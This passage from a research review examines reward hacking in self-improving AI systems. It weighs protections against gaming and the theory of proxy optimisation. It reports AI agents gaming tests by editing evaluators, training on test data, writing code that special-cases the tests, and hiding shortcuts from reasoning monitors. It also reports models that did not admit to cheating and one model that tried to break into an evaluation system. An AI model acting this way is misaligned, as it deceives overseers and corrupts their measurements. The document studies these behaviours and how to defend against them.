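The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training models on the answers they had accepted, whatever the model's size. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, which suggests that training had removed some rare correct answers. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, report a similar pattern, in which benchmark scores rose while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

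Song and colleagues filtered the answers to each problem separately. The voting experiments show that training on some problems can also improve answers to others, so a model may still improve on a problem where the gap is small.

### Judges that change with the model

Researchers hoped that self-rewarding training would improve a model's judging along with its writing. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on how well the model judges at the start. They measured how often a model's grades for its own answers agreed with GPT-5's, then corrupted some of the grades.

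For Llama 3.1 8B on a safety task, initial agreement was 84.8%, and three rounds of training raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. When agreement was reduced to about 81%, training produced almost no gain. At 72% agreement, the share of good answers fell by 13.3 points, and at 17% it fell to 11.6%. The level of agreement below which training did harm varied with the model and the task, so 80% is not a general threshold. GPT-5 also supplied the measure of good answers, so its errors would affect the results.

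Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training with a frozen judge, an unchanging copy of the original model. Both versions made the same first update. When initial agreement was 72%, the model with the changing judge lost another 12.8 points over the next two rounds, while the model with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Most of the damage therefore came from the feedback between writer and judge rather than from the corrupted grades themselves.

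Freezing the judge can weaken the training signal, however. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but delivered much less of the update that correct labels would have produced. Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss in final accuracy with their fixed votes. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so it's not clear how much freezing the judge usually weakens training.

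In some systems, more of the evaluation changes during training. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, one model writes problems and another solves them. The first model gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are split about evenly, which keeps the problems challenging, but the solver still learns from the majority vote among its own answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a follow-up to self-rewarding training in which the model also judges its own judgments. This made its grades agree better with other judgments, but the same model still produced every score.

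A judge that changes during training can work when the answers are easy enough to check. He et al. trained models on Countdown, the arithmetic game on which *Countdown-Code* is based, by having each model write a solution and then check it. Around step 200 the model's grades became less accurate, apparently because it had started to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. He et al. class this as an external reward because arithmetic has a definite answer, though the model being trained was still judging its own work. The results also depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version trained to follow them improved from about 60% to over 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the version without that training worked with only one.

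## Which protections have worked, and how well?

Designers can try to stop a system from changing its evaluator, seeing it, or benefiting from its flaws. Researchers have measured how well each kind of protection works. Several protections sharply reduced gaming in tests, but each left some way to game the evaluation, and some also interfered with legitimate work.

### Locking the evaluator

Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code for this reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use markers had no such protection, so node 114 could delete them. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well this kind of protection works. Their agents train small machine-learning models in a folder that also holds the test data and the script that computes the score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, recognising images and classifying the sentiment of sentences.

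Atinafu and Cohen compared four levels of protection. With no protection, the agent could edit the scoring script and use the test data in training. The second setting locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of the script stored elsewhere, so edits to the local copy had no effect. The third left the script editable but blocked access to the test data during training, and the fourth combined both protections. They then ran scripted attacks that always tried both kinds of cheating, 120 times for each setting and language model.

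| Protection | Success of editing the evaluator | Success of training on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Locking the evaluation script does not stop leakage, because an agent can train a model on the test data without changing the script. Suppose a model gets 80% of new examples right, and an agent then trains it on the 1,000 test examples and their answers. The model might now get 99% of the test examples right, and the script would correctly report that score, but the model would be no better on any other examples.

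Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents told only to improve the score. These agents edited the evaluator in about half their runs and never read the test data during training, so locking the evaluator cut successful gaming from about 50% to zero. Atinafu and Cohen ran each language model as two differently designed agents, so a rate of almost exactly half could mean that one agent nearly always edited the evaluator and the other hardly ever did.

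The language models were TinyLlama and a small Qwen model, which are much weaker than current agents. Their failure to use the test data is therefore weak evidence about how current agents would behave, especially as stronger agents trained on test questions in PostTrainBench. Locking the evaluator also increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%, although the full protection added only about 2% when an agent changed nothing. The block on test data can also miss a file that the agent opens through a separate program.

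Making test files read-only is a simpler protection. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested it on coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly. The tests were altered to contradict the written task, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that expects a different answer for the same input. An agent that passes must have violated the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, despite being told not to modify the tests.

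Read-only files helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. They did not stop other methods. Some programs counted how often they had been called and gave a different answer the second time. Others returned an object that compared as equal to any value. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, so making the files read-only removed only part of their cheating.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites marked blocks of a program. It recommends checking that the code outside those blocks has not changed, and running the rewritten function twice on the same input to see whether the answers match. The second check should catch a function that simply counts its calls and changes its answer accordingly. Google Cloud does not say how much gaming these measures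 prevent.

### Hiding the tests

Google Cloud also recommends putting the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but partly because the tests expect wrong answers, which an agent has almost no way to produce without seeing them. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the agent would cheat in some other way.

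Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, while read-only access did not. Agents use test results to find their mistakes, but the same feedback can help them game the tests. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each, raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

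### Public and private scores in AIDE²

AIDE² deals with this trade-off with two sets of scores. In the inner loop, the research agent works to raise a public score, then chooses one solution per task to submit. The outer loop grades those solutions on private data and keeps a rewritten agent only if its average private score is the highest so far. Rewrites may change how the research agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits, but they cannot change the rule for comparing private scores.

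Suppose a rewrite makes the agent better at exploiting quirks of the public data, so that its average public score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 but its private score falls from 0.75 to 0.73. A loop that selected on public scores would keep the rewrite, while AIDE² rejects it. Srikanth and colleagues report that, over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score. Some of these may have been real improvements that scored poorly on the private data by chance, since the private scores are noisy.

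The main run accepted seven of 99 rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two other runs accepted two and four. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from the main run on four benchmarks not used for selection, on all of which higher scores are better. They measured gaming on a separate set of kernel tasks.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest problems) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) | Kernel cases gamed |
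|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% | 21 of 38 |
| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% | 15 of 38 |
| Step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 12 of 38 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% | 15 of 38 |

The benchmark results are good evidence that most of the improvement was real. An agent that had only learned to exploit the selection tasks would have been unlikely to do better at weather forecasting. The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on three of the four benchmarks, and probably on the fourth, WeatherBench 2, where the starting agent's results varied widely. It did not beat the step 47 agent on every benchmark.

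### How much did gaming fall?

The evidence on gaming is weaker. As in Weco's earlier kernel study, the researchers compared each kernel's speed-up when run alone with its effect on training a larger model. They counted it as gaming when a kernel was more than 2% faster alone but either kept less than half of that gain in training or crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

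With only 38 cases, each one is worth 2.6 percentage points. If the starting and final agents were equally prone to gaming, and the cases were independent, a difference of nine or more cases would occur about one time in 15, so the fall is suggestive but not firmly established. The final agent beat the human-built one by only three cases, and chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. All the agents worked on the same cases, so comparing them case by case would give a clearer answer.

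As in the earlier study, a real speed-up can look like gaming if the kernel accounts for little of the training time. Because the rate is a share of all 38 cases, it would also fall if an agent found fewer speed-ups of any kind.

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a reminder that the final agent adds to every request for code, telling the language model that its solutions will be scored on private data and that it should prefer methods that generalise. The final agent also asks again when the model returns almost no code, and it has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky high score. The researchers replayed that rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed the agent's choice, so it can't explain the fall there. An obvious next experiment would be to remove the reminder and repeat the kernel tests.

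Another change addressed a fault outside the research agent. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair was sensible, but it shows that code inside the agent could affect how private scoring ran. A patch that counted failed cases as passes would also have raised the grade, and the fixed selection rule would presumably have accepted it. Part of the rise in the selection grade may also come from the repair rather than better research, though the repair wouldn't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

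Weco AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because all of the researchers work for the company and the human-built agent is a version of its product. An independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the lower gaming rate.

### Repairing the evaluator's flaws

Locks and hidden tests don't fix a weak evaluator. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common such weaknesses are. They asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, without showing them the evaluator's code. The models found ways to pass 323 of the tasks (16%) without doing the work. One task required a virtual display with three screen sizes. An agent instead replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected answers.

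One protection is a loop that improves the evaluator. A hacker model, which can read the evaluator's code, tries to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, a fixer model changes the evaluator to block the trick. A solver model then attempts the task honestly, and the system discards the change if the solver fails. The hacker then tries again. Fixers share patches between tasks that use the same code.

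Reading the code helped the hacker find less obvious flaws. KernelBench calculates a speed-up by dividing the original program's running time by the new kernel's. On one task, the hacker made the original program do useless multiplications before each measurement, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862x. This trick did not appear in any of the 49 attempts made without access to the code.

To test the result, Zhong, Segal and colleagues collected 15 published methods of gaming KernelBench and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt 133 attacks based on them. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the original evaluator and never against the repaired one. Without hints, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The loop that repaired the evaluator used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, so a weaker defender can evidently stop a stronger attacker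 if it has more information. When the loop ran without access to the evaluator's code or shared patches, 52% of the hinted Gemini attacks still worked.

An evaluator that scores 0% on this set may still be insecure. The researchers generated the attacks once and replayed them against each repaired version, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. They also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12x, but a false gain of 2x could easily win a round in an improvement loop.

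The held-out attacks all failed from the eighth round onward, but the hacker inside the loop was still finding new tricks when the run stopped after 14 rounds, which suggests that flaws remained. Testing with held-out published methods can show that the repairs cover those methods and close variants, but not how many other methods exist.

On KernelBench, the repairs also made the final evaluator reject every honest solution from both Gemini and Claude. The solver there was a fixed reference solution, chosen to save computing. It never used the standard PyTorch function for submitting a custom kernel, so the fixers blocked that function without noticing. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions and had it relax the checks. After that, honest solutions passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and the held-out attacks still failed.

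Results were less impressive on Terminal Bench, which has many kinds of tasks. The solver there was a language model. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for attacks based on known methods, and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. Changing the checks cannot fix some tasks. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment this leaves the same evidence as simply deleting the file.

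Precautions can conflict. Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds for AlphaEvolve, so that a program gets the same test inputs each time and can't score well just by drawing easy ones. The repaired KernelBench evaluator uses unpredictable seeds, so that programs can't be tailored to the inputs. A designer could get both benefits by testing all programs in a round on the same inputs, then drawing new ones for the next round.

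### Instructions and a way to stop

Prompted self-criticism had mixed results, but explicit instructions sometimes work much better. *ImpossibleBench* tested four prompts on 103 contest problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape its code to pass them. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Removing only the instruction to pass all the tests left both models' cheating rates above 85%.

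The effect was much smaller on the tasks from real software projects. A strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Testing a prompt only on short problems can therefore make it look more effective than it is.

Giving agents a way to stop was more effective on the larger tasks. The researchers told the models that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a particular phrase to end the run and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on solvable tasks fell only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

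Neither measure changes what the evaluator rewards. If an improvement loop gives no credit for reporting a bad test, an agent that stops and reports it will score lower than one that games it. Selection would then favour versions without the instruction, much as the Self-Taught Optimizer favoured versions that ignored its limits. A loop that used this protection would need to keep the instruction outside the editable code and give some credit for a correct report.

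### Model judges or held-out tests?

Designers need to notice when a protection fails. *EvilGenie*, by Gabor and colleagues, compared two ways to detect gaming: held-out tests and language models that read the agent's final code. The held-out tests were a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers judged that seven were cases of gaming, three used a guess for difficult inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

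The held-out tests also missed some cases. Claude wrote three solutions that relied on a guess but passed every test, because the benchmark had few tests that would expose it. Some attempts to store answers failed even the visible tests, so a search for suspicious passes would not find them.

The model judges did better on problems with a clear specification. On these, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. GPT-5 missed two cases on ambiguous problems. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to the judges. However, the comparison is based on about a dozen cases of gaming, and only four were on clear problems. A judge that missed a quarter of all gaming would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all four.

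The true number of misses could also be higher, because people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged, and the researchers assumed the rest were honest.

Cheating is harder to detect in larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models used as judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real software projects. In one case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but the benchmark had altered the test to require the program to prefer an outdated one. The agent followed the test, and the judge accepted its explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older code.

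*EvilGenie* and AIDE² use held-out tests for different purposes, so the *EvilGenie* result doesn't necessarily undermine AIDE²'s reliance on held-out scores instead of a judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues used the tests to detect gaming, so an honest program that failed one counted as a false alarm. AIDE² uses them only to choose which agent to keep, and an agent whose solutions fail on private data should score lower whether the cause is cheating, overfitting or an ordinary bug. None of the stored-answer solutions in *EvilGenie* passed all the held-out tests on a clear problem, so these tests would have worked reasonably well for selection.

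A guess can still pass held-out tests that resemble the visible tests too closely. Held-out tests also become less independent each time the loop uses their scores to choose a version, and AIDE² shows its outer agent these scores after every round. Anthropic's automated researchers worked out the right answers to some test questions from repeated scores alone. A second set of tests, used only at the end, can reveal this kind of overfitting. A judge might catch both problems by looking for code that seems designed for the tests.

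### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge can read both this reasoning and the code. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make gaming harder to detect without making it less common.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

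A simple example shows how penalising the reasoning could produce this result. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a test and loses 0.6 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, so their average reward is 0.3. A shortcut that always works gets 0.4 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training will therefore favour shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. A penalty above 0.7 would reduce the reward for mentioned shortcuts below the honest average, but unmentioned ones would still get the highest reward.

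Solution features that Google associates with gaming became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260. The ones the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the model was improving a great deal.

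In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking-related terms in the first run. That run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Models' reasoning can fail to reveal cheating even without such pressure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests in which models had to find hidden text by breaking into simulated computers. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was off limits. The models often did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they did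 not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI therefore uses a model that reviews both reasoning and actions, and its staff also read the records. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the evaluation system had been less secure.

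## Is gaming intrinsic to improvement that a system judges for itself?

Every protection that researchers have tested left some way to game the evaluation. One explanation is that gaming follows from selecting on any imperfect score, so designers can reduce it but never remove it. Another is that gaming is an engineering fault that designers can fix by keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach. Gaming may also depend mainly on the model that proposes the changes, since some models try exploits often and others rarely do.

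These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "intrinsic" could mean that gaming is always possible, that it is likely in a long search, or that it is unavoidable.

### Goodhart's law as a selection problem

The argument from selection usually starts with Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

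Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart, in which a high score partly reflects error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed because height predicts ability only roughly. In extremal Goodhart, which is harder to anticipate, a relationship that held for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones.

A simple model shows how much of a gain selection can falsify. Suppose each proposed change has a true gain V, and the evaluator reports a score M = V + E, where E is its error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

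average true gain at score M = M × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If the true gain V and the evaluation error E have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real on average. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1 and the loop keeps the best of 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages about 4.6 and its true gain about 2.3. With a perfect evaluator, the loop would have kept a candidate with an average true gain of about 3.2.

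The designers would overestimate their progress by a factor of two, but the progress would be real. With a million candidates, the winner's true gain would rise to about 3.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise notes that if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism at work, the true reward would always rise with the proxy.

Not all of the error in this model is gaming, since E also includes noise and honest overfitting.

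### What changes when errors are heavy-tailed

The outlook is worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a system that accepts only candidates scoring above a rising threshold. They proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back towards the average for all candidates. A very high score then almost always results from one huge error. If the errors are independent but their tail is light enough, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising instead.

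El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form can occur when the measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution. Among the top candidates, higher scores then tend to go with worse results.

They also give a rough rule for such cases. If the score and the goal correlate at ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the best of 1,000 would require about 0.9999995, which few benchmarks could come close to.

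It's unclear how often real errors are this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. Errors in code benchmarks can be much worse. One exploit of KernelBench produced a reported speed-up of 93,862x. Capping the score limits the size of an error, but an exploit can still score higher than a genuine solution. The compiler that returned saved answers beat a genuine one with a score of only 97%.

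An evaluator's errors can cause trouble even if they aren't strictly heavy-tailed. Suppose a loop has 1,000 candidates whose true gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator measures 995 of them perfectly, but the other five exploit a fault that adds 10 points to their scores. The highest scorer will almost certainly be the best of those five. Its score will be about 11.2 and its true gain about 1.2, compared with a true gain of about 3.2 for the winner if none had used the exploit.

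The evaluator would look reasonably accurate in an ordinary check, because its scores correlate at about 0.82 with the true gains across all 1,000 candidates. A designer who measured the variance of the errors and assumed they were normally distributed would expect the winner's true gain to be about 7.4.

Longer searches are also more likely to find exploits. If each candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of using an exploit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how this affects the candidate that the loop keeps.

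| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Average true gain of the winner | Average true gain if no exploit existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.50 | 3.85 |

Searching 1,000 candidates therefore gives a worse result than searching 100, although the winning score is higher. The result recovers slightly at 10,000 because the loop can then choose the best of about ten candidates that use the exploit.

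The model leaves out much of what can happen in a real loop. A real loop builds on earlier winners, so one successful exploit can affect every later version. The loop may also find real improvements worth more than the exploit, or its developers may notice an absurd score and repair the evaluator.

### When a score cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could be sure that a higher proxy reward would never come with a lower true reward. They call such a proxy unhackable. They considered environments with a finite number of states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. The policies, or rules for choosing actions, could include random choices.

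Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy along with every small change to its probabilities. Both the set of all policies and the set of all policies that come close to the best possible reward meet this condition. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

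Their cleaning robot example helps to explain why random choices matter. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy gives the robot one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. That changes if the robot can choose at random. One policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, for an average proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

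The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a set always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a minor condition in that result. The corrected condition is that the frequencies with which the policies take each action in each state, plotted as one point per policy, must not all lie on one line.

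A loop that edits only its harness, and keeps the harness under a fixed length, can choose from only finitely many programs. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rule out an unhackable score for such a loop. However, the proof that such a score exists starts from the true reward, which designers of real systems usually can't write down.

An unhackable proxy can also produce a false gain, in which the proxy reward rises but the true reward does not. The robot that must either clean a room or leave it has an unhackable proxy, but when it switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward stays at 1.

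Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if no search would ever find them. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes might in theory do more good by solving climate change, for which it would get no reward, but it is very unlikely to discover how.

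### Qualities that the evaluator leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026) make the strongest claim for the argument from selection. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluator measures only some of them. They assume that the agent responds to its evaluation, since otherwise training it would be pointless. The agent then puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer wants.

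The size of the effect depends on what they call the alignment gap, λ. It is the degree to which the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If the designer gives a quality a weight of w and the evaluator rewards it with a weight of r, the agent acts as if its weight were

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it

(1 − λ)w if it does not

Suppose a program's speed and reliability matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator measures only speed and gives it the same weight as the designer does. An agent with a λ of 0.5 will spend 80% of its effort on speed, one with a λ of 0.1 will spend 55%, and one with a λ of 0 will spend 50%.

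This explains well why an agent neglects some qualities, but it doesn't show that gaming is inevitable. The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, not with its own earlier versions. If the agent with a λ of 0.5 gets twice as much effort to spend, it will divide that effort in the same proportions, and both speed and reliability will rise by 41%. The agent still neglects reliability, but it has improved. The theorem also requires λ to be greater than zero, so the outcome depends partly on the agent's dispositions.

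Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools have at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools have at least 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. SpecBench's results on larger programs fit this argument. But a single test can exercise many interactions at once, and some interactions hardly matter, so counting them probably overstates how fast evaluation falls behind.

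### Can an automatic check be perfect?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed change. They prove that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if candidates can be arbitrary programs with unlimited running time.

The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate performs badly, so the gate was wrong to accept it. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate performs well, so the gate has missed an improvement. A gate that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each candidate. Such a candidate still exists when the gate is hidden, though it is harder to construct.

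A time limit prevents this trick, because a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself will exceed the limit. If both running time and the number of candidates are limited, a system can check every candidate and will find one that raises the time-limited score if one exists. But that score is only a proxy for the true score, and a candidate that raises it can lower the true score.

Moser and colleagues give an example that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each change makes the program solve one more task quickly but fail another entirely. The first change therefore raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The gate has correctly detected a higher measured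 score every time, even though the program now solves half as many tasks.

The program did not need access to the evaluator or any information about it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also stress that their impossibility results concern worst cases and do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates.

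### Does separating the system from its evaluator cure it?

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the best recent argument for keeping evaluation separate from the agent. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, they conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. Their agents wrote programs to play Atari games, wrote tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers measured how well each program actually played but didn't show the agents the results.

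The agents' own tests were almost useless as a guide to how well their programs played. GPT-5.5 gave its final programs full marks on all five games, but its Pong program lost by the maximum of 21 points and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play.

The researchers then added a sealed audit, which compared each new program with the current one in hidden games. It rejected clear regressions, and the agent saw only whether the change had been accepted. The table shows average final scores on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5.

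| Model | No protection | Agent's own tests decide | Sealed audit | Audit with its scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

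All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no protection, which is fairly strong evidence that the audit helped. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each average comes from only three runs, and in some cases the results varied enormously between runs. For MiniMax-M2.7, the audit was hardly better than letting the agent's own tests decide.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more careful self-testing may not be enough. Let α be the chance that a gate rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let d be the largest difference in probability that any observation available to the agent can have between the two cases. Then

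α + β ≥ 1 − d

If d is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. Further reasoning about the same evidence cannot bring the total below 80%. This minimum is much lower when the agent's evidence distinguishes good changes from bad ones, as it can when the agent runs a reliable test it did not write.

Separating the evaluator from the system it judges works well against tampering, as the locked evaluators showed, and could have stopped H59. But a separate evaluator can still be weak, as GenProg's tests were, and the five false winners in the selection example didn't need access to the evaluator.

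Complete separation also prevents a system from improving its evaluator, which it may need to do as it gets better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests checking such revisions by running the old and new evaluators on the same fixed set of candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. Suppose the new evaluator accepts 20 candidates that the old one rejected, and 18 of them are harmful according to the reference. The revision has then made the test easier to pass without improving it. This check requires some part of the evaluation to stay outside the loop.

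### The Gödel machine replaces tests with proofs

A loop could avoid weak tests by accepting only changes that it can prove are useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that does this. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which describe the machine's hardware, its original code, its environment and its utility function u, a formal statement of its goal. The machine runs a rewrite only after proving that

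u(run the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program)

A rewrite can change anything in the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrites the present program might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be worse. The instructions for building proofs can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's own state, so an invalid proof can't get a rewrite accepted.

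The machine judges its own improvements and can rewrite the code that judges them, so it is a counterexample to the idea that self-judgement must lead to false gains. But the guarantee covers only the stated utility and depends on the axioms.

If the axioms contradict each other, the machine can prove anything, including that a useless rewrite is an improvement. Axioms can also be consistent but false. For example, if they state that the lists a program has to sort never contain repeated numbers, the machine could prove that a faster routine that drops repeats is better. The proof would be valid, but the routine would fail on real lists with repeated numbers.

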